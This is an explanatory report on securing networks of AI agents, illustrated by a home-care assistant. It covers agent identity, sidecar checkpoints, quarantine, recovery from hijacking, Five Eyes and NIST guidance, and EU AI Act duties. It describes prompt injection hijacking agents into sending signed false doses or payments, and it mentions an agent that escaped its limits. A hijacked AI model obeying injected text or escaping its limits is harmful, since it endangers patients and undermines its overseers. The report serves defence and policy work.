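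Limiting the system makes it less useful, but the loss is smaller if the owner separates high-stakes tasks from open-ended ones. The home-care assistant could read and summarise any mail in a session that has no tools for payments, the lock or medication. Payments would go through a fixed program that accepts only saved accounts. The door would open only for people on a list that the patient or her daughter edits by hand, and a medication reminder would change only after a call to the pharmacy. If the electricity company really changed its bank account, the daughter would have to enter the new number herself, perhaps once every few years.

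This works well for the patient because her high-stakes tasks are few and repetitive, but less well for an agent whose open-ended work is itself dangerous. A programmer's agent, for example, may need to read strangers' code, run commands and use the company's internal systems in a single task. Meta suggests letting the agent read only material from trusted authors, but then it can't help with anyone else's code. Meta also expects that its rule won't fit some popular uses, such as agents that work in the background, where asking a person for approval would be disruptive or ineffective. It is studying whether other AI agents could give the approval instead, but an attacker might be able to fool those agents too.

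## Identity, containment, recovery and legal duties across the network

The pharmacy, the care agency and the electricity company each run their own systems, and the patient's family controls none of them. However well the family limits the home-care assistant, they can't stop the pharmacy's agent from misleading other patients, and they can't correct a false note in the care agency's records. Solving these problems takes rules and technical checks that several companies share.

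### How an agent proves who it is

A company can sign its agent card much as a publisher signs a skill. To check the signature, the recipient needs the company's public key and has to know that the key belongs to the company. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and its partner agencies, recommends a trusted registry that links each agent's identity to the roles it may perform. Systems should refuse any agent or key that is not in the registry.

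Suppose the pharmacy's agent wants to tell the home-care assistant that a dose has changed. The checks could work like this:

1. The pharmacy registers its agent's public key and the kinds of message the agent may send.
2. The assistant checks the signature on the agent card against the registered key. A copy of the card with an attacker's web address fails, because the attacker cannot sign it with the pharmacy's key.
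3. The two agents connect through mutual TLS, a form of the encryption that protects websites. Both sides have to prove that they hold their secret keys.
4. The pharmacy's agent signs the message, which includes a serial number and the time. The assistant rejects the message if someone has altered it or is resending an old one.
5. Ordinary code checks whether the registry allows this agent to change a dose.

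The signature in step 4 is useful even over a secure connection because it can prove to others which side wrote a message. The guidance recommends mutual TLS so that a sender can't later deny having sent a message, but TLS protects messages with keys that both sides share, so a recording of the conversation can't provide that proof. The guidance separately recommends signing commands.

Qiao and colleagues tested fake agent cards without such checks in place, and they say attacks between agents are hard to detect because there is no validation system. A registry would stop an attacker from impersonating the pharmacy, but he could still register a fake pharmacy under a different name unless the registry's operator also checks that the pharmacy has a licence.

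### Genuine agents with false messages

A valid signature does not show that a message is true. If a malicious email hijacks the pharmacy's agent, the agent will use its real key to sign a message containing a false dose. This could happen with any of the models in the public competition, since CAISI reports at least one successful attack against each of them.

The guidance also recommends attestation, in which an agent proves that it is running the expected, unmodified code. This could reveal that an attacker has replaced the program. But a prompt injection changes only the text the model reads, so an agent hijacked this way would still pass.

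A trusted identity can delay the discovery of an attack. In one of the guidance's hypothetical scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because they appear to show a trusted agent doing its job.

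Identity is more useful for establishing who acted for whom. If the assistant logs in to the pharmacy's website with the patient's password, the pharmacy cannot tell whether she or the assistant cancelled a delivery. In *Back to the Future*, a post for NIST, Fisher (2026) argues that agents need a strong identity foundation. According to Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI*, Fisher warns against sharing credentials, using long-lived access tokens and relying too much on human approval.

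NIST followed this in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), which sets out ten design principles. Biometric Update summarises them in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke. The agent should also leave a record of its actions that it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle.

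Some of the necessary tools already exist, and *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, describes several that NIST mentions. A method called DPoP reduces the risk that a thief can use a stolen access token. Transaction Tokens pass details of the original authorisation along a chain of calls, so a company at the end of the chain could see that a request began with the patient's assistant. How consumer services can distinguish people from agents is still an open question, which matters to a patient whose assistant uses ordinary websites.

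### A checkpoint beside each agent

In August 2026, Tran and colleagues proposed enforcing security rules in the network instead of relying on the agent. They would give each agent a "sidecar", a separate program that intercepts everything the agent tries to send or do outside itself. A control plane, a central system that the agents cannot change, would send the rules to all the sidecars.

The sidecar first checks whether a fixed rule, such as a list of permitted tools or a limit on the number of messages, can settle the request. If so, ordinary code decides. If the answer depends on the circumstances, a second component considers the user's intention, the current task, the sensitivity of the data and the agent's recent actions. For example, a clinic may need a patient's medical details, but a restaurant taking her booking does not. The sidecar then carries out one of four decisions, shown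 here with invented examples.

| What the assistant tries to do | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the pharmacy when the tablets will arrive | Allow | The request reveals nothing new |
| Send the care agency a hospital letter to rearrange a visit | Redact | The agency needs the appointment time but not the diagnosis |
| Send bank details to an unknown agent | Deny | No task permits this |
| Send the list of tablets to a new doctor | Ask for approval | The request may be genuine |

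An injected instruction can mislead the assistant without changing the sidecar's fixed rules. The sidecar can also work with agents from different makers because it doesn't need access to their internal design. But it protects only the traffic that passes through it, so an attacker can bypass it if a robot has its own Bluetooth connection, like the Unitree models that researchers broke into.

Tran and colleagues describe a reference design and give no measurements, so nobody knows how many attacks it would stop or how much it would slow agents down. They also point out that an attacker could manipulate the information the agent supplies about its task so that the second component approves a harmful request. The sidecar cannot control what others do with data once it leaves the company.

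The design also covers only outgoing traffic, so a false dose from the pharmacy's agent would still reach the assistant. Checking incoming messages is harder because the sidecar would need information from a sender who may lie or leave things out. Tran and colleagues suggest that senders could attach verifiable labels agreed in advance, but a hijacked sender could put a genuine label on a false dose.

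### Rate limits, segmentation and quarantine

Containment can also limit how far and fast an attack spreads. In the earlier example of a worm, cutting each assistant's messages from ten a day to five would lower the reproduction number from 1.7 to 0.85, so the infection would die out. The same limit would keep the pharmacy's agent from doing its job, which may require writing to hundreds of patients a day. A limit on new contacts would be less disruptive, but wouldn't stop a worm from spreading among agents that are already in contact. Neither limit would have stopped the thief, who needed only one payment of £84.

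Segmentation divides a network into parts so that a break-in at one does not give access to the rest. The guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners describes an invented company that uses an agent to sort customer support requests. The company adds an outside scheduling component and checks the component's permissions only at start-up. When an attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps relying on the old approval. The attacker reaches customer accounts, then moves to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Separate networks would have made the move to those agents harder, and a new permission check for each request might have stopped the attack sooner.

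Quarantine goes further and cuts a suspected agent off from the others. The guidance recommends automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and keeping agents away from systems where they could change the logs, because investigators will need them.

Completely isolating the home-care patient's assistant could be dangerous, because she may miss her heart tablets if it stops working. The quarantine should prevent the assistant from making payments, operating the door lock or messaging other agents, but leave the existing medication reminders running on a device that the assistant can't change. The guidance similarly recommends that agents keep some functions when others fail.

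An attacker could also cause a quarantine deliberately by sending suspicious messages through the pharmacy's agent. Other companies may then block the agent, and patients who were never attacked would lose contact with their pharmacy. Companies therefore need another way to reach one another, such as a telephone number they have checked in advance.

### Cleaning up after a hijacking

Suppose the false note about a replacement carer arrives on Monday and the daughter notices it on Friday. By then, the care agency's agent has copied the note, and the assistant has read other messages from the same attacker. A sensible recovery would go in this order:

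1. Disconnect the assistant from the door, the bank and other agents, and save a copy of its logs and memory.
2. Revoke its passwords, keys and access tokens at every company that accepts them.
3. Find and remove the false note, along with any summaries or plans based on it.
4. Replace altered tools, skills and settings with versions from before the attack.
5. Tell the care agency and anyone else who received the false information.
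6. Test the assistant with limited permissions before reconnecting it.

Revoking a stolen credential works only if every service that accepts it stops doing so. Grafana Labs missed one stolen credential after the TanStack attack. A service that has stored an old approval may also continue to let the attacker in. NIST (2026) published final guidelines in September to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers. Short-lived tokens would help too, because a stolen token that expires after ten minutes is of little use after that. But an agent that is still hijacked can request a new one.

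Deleting the original note isn't enough if the assistant has written a summary that includes the false carer. If the software records which notes came from which messages, someone can find everything that came from Monday's email. Without those records, the family could restore Sunday's backup. That would remove the false note but also four days of genuine changes, perhaps including a new dose from the doctor. Someone would have to check those changes with the people who sent them before adding them again.

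Rolling back a component has a similar drawback, because the last version from before the attack may have a security flaw that a later update fixed. If the model itself contains a backdoor, there may be no clean version to return to.

The notices to other companies also need signatures, or an attacker could send false ones to get agents to delete genuine records. Even a perfect clean-up can't make a leaked medical letter private again or undo a burglary.

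### How little research covers recovery

The November 2026 review by Truong-Le and colleagues found 452 separate safeguards in its sources. It sorted them by what they do.

| Type of safeguard | Examples | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Lists of permitted tools, checks on origin | 247 | 54.6% |
| Detective | Injection filters, scanners | 141 | 31.2% |
| Containment | Sandboxes, least privilege | 48 | 10.6% |
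| Corrective | Removing false memories, rolling back software | 14 | 3.1% |
| Recovery | Revoking credentials, notifying others | 2 | 0.4% |

Only 32 of the 278 tested pairs of safeguard and attack showed strong protection. Protection was partial in 107 and limited in 139, and researchers had not tested another 382 pairs. A company that chooses a safeguard from this literature will therefore often have no evidence that it works against the attack the company is worried about.

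The exact counts are less certain than the overall imbalance. Two coders working independently listed 412 and 218 safeguards, with 172 in common, and agreed on the type of about 69% of the shared entries they compared. The line between types is also unclear. For example, the review classes logging as recovery in its definitions but mentions audit logs in its results as a way to detect attacks.

Companies have revoked passwords and restored backups for decades. A review of attacks on AI agents would miss much of that experience, so the low figure for recovery doesn't mean that companies have no way to recover. But ordinary backups don't show which of an agent's memories came from a malicious email, and the review found little research on that kind of problem.

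### Government advice

The main international guidance comes from six agencies in the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The US National Security Agency announced it on 30 April (NSA, 2026), and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency followed on 1 May (CISA, 2026).

Under the guidance, developers should give each agent its own identity and build in ways to interrupt it and restore an earlier version. Vendors and operators should introduce agents gradually, test their plans for dealing with a hijacking and require human approval for actions with serious consequences. Operators should also monitor agents continuously and decide in advance who is accountable for errors.

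It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that do not involve sensitive information. By that standard, a care agency should not give the home-care assistant control of the patient's door, money or medication. However, the guidance is only advice, so ignoring it does not in itself break the law. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a note from a law firm, predicts that expectations will rise and advises organisations to keep records of how they reduce risks.

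The United States is also developing technical standards. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out a plan in February 2026 to support industry-led standards, shared open-source protocols and research on agent security and identity. A paper on agent identity published that month drew more than 600 responses, which helped shape October's ten principles. Biometric Update reports that demonstrations and a practical guide will follow. Until then, the initiative mostly offers companies direction rather than finished standards.

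Separate advice deals with agents that escape their limits, as OpenAI's did in July. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test the most advanced models. These companies should watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that it is contained before agents resume work, and notify the government. The practices don't cover a care agency that uses a finished product. Parnes (2026) objects in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's playbook leaves victims such as Hugging Face exposed.

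### Binding duties in the European Union

The EU AI Act's main cybersecurity rules for AI systems do not apply yet. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change how a system is used or what it produces. Where appropriate, this includes protection against malicious inputs and poisoned training data or model components. High-risk systems must also be resilient to errors that arise when they interact with people or other systems.

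The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has moved the EU AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring. For AI in certain products that already have to meet EU safety rules, the duties move to 2 August 2028.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2025 to companies that make general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. They must test these models against attacks, protect them and the computers they run on, and report serious incidents. These duties help prevent model theft, but they don't make the maker responsible for every payment a customer's agent sends to a thief.

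| Rules | Who they apply to | Legal force | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes guidance | Developers, vendors and operators of agents | Advice | Since April 2026 |
| NIST identity principles | Designers of agent identity systems | Advice | Since October 2026 |
| US incident practices | Developers of the most advanced models | Advice | Since October 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Makers of models with systemic risk | Binding | Since August 2025 |
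| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Makers of high-risk systems | Binding | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

The Act's strictest rules don't apply to a system just because it could cause harm. Article 15 might not cover the home-care assistant at all if it were sold in the EU, because paying bills and changing the heating are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Its medication functions could bring it under Article 15 from the later date if they made it a medical device that needs outside approval.

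Some duties extend beyond one company. Under Article 25, the maker of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with suppliers of the tools and components built into it, so that the maker gets the information and access it needs to comply. Suppliers of most free and open-source tools are exempt, so this requirement would not cover many of the packages and skills that attackers have used. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must monitor it, suspend its use if it presents a serious enough risk, and report serious incidents. A care agency could have these duties, but a family using the assistant privately would not.

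The pharmacy's agent is probably not a component of the patient's assistant, so Article 25 would not require an agreement between their makers. The Act regulates each system separately, and none of these articles makes one company responsible for a whole chain of independent agents. Even if every company followed the rules that apply to it, the false dose could still pass from one agent to the next.

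Data protection law already fills part of this gap. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must normally report a breach of personal data to the regulator within 72 hours of learning about it. It must also tell the people affected if the breach is likely to create a high risk for them. The UK has similar rules. A breach can involve unauthorised changes as well as leaks, so adding a false carer to the agency's records could count. But these rules would not cover a harmful act that involved no breach of personal data, such as an agent turning down the heating to meet a savings target.

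### Who can switch the agents off

A central operator could stop an attack much faster than thousands of families acting separately. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend a central point that checks an agent's identity and permissions for each request. Its operator can block a hijacked agent everywhere at once, but an attacker who takes it over may be able to approve their own requests or shut down every agent.

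A made-up example shows how this risk can cancel out the benefit. Suppose a company runs 100,000 home-care assistants, each serving one patient, and attackers would hijack 2,000 of them in an average year. A central shut-off that halves this number prevents 1,000 hijackings a year. But if attackers also have a 1% chance each year of taking over the centre, and through it all 100,000 assistants, that adds an average of 1,000 hijackings a year. The takeover would also be harder to deal with than separate attacks, because carers could not visit every patient on the same day.

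Limiting what the centre can do reduces the harm an attacker could cause by taking it over. If the centre can disconnect an assistant from the lock and the bank but can't open the door or make a payment, the attacker can cause an outage but not a wave of burglaries. Local reminders would continue during the outage. A shut-off order could also expire after a day unless a second organisation renewed it, which would make it harder for a government or company to silence lawful users for long.

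Monitoring also creates a privacy risk. The guidance recommends recording agents' prompts, tool calls, use of memory and internal reasoning. In the patient's case, such a log would contain her medical letters and show when she is at home. A thief, a curious employee or a controlling relative could misuse it. The centre could instead receive only a record of which agents contact one another and how often, while the full log stayed in her home. That record would be enough to detect a worm that suddenly writes to everyone, but not a single false dose from the pharmacy.

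The case for a narrow power to disconnect agents is therefore stronger than the case for a central store of everything they read and write. But that power still depends on people being willing to use it. OpenAI's on-call staff, for example, saw no need to stop a test after the security alert in June.
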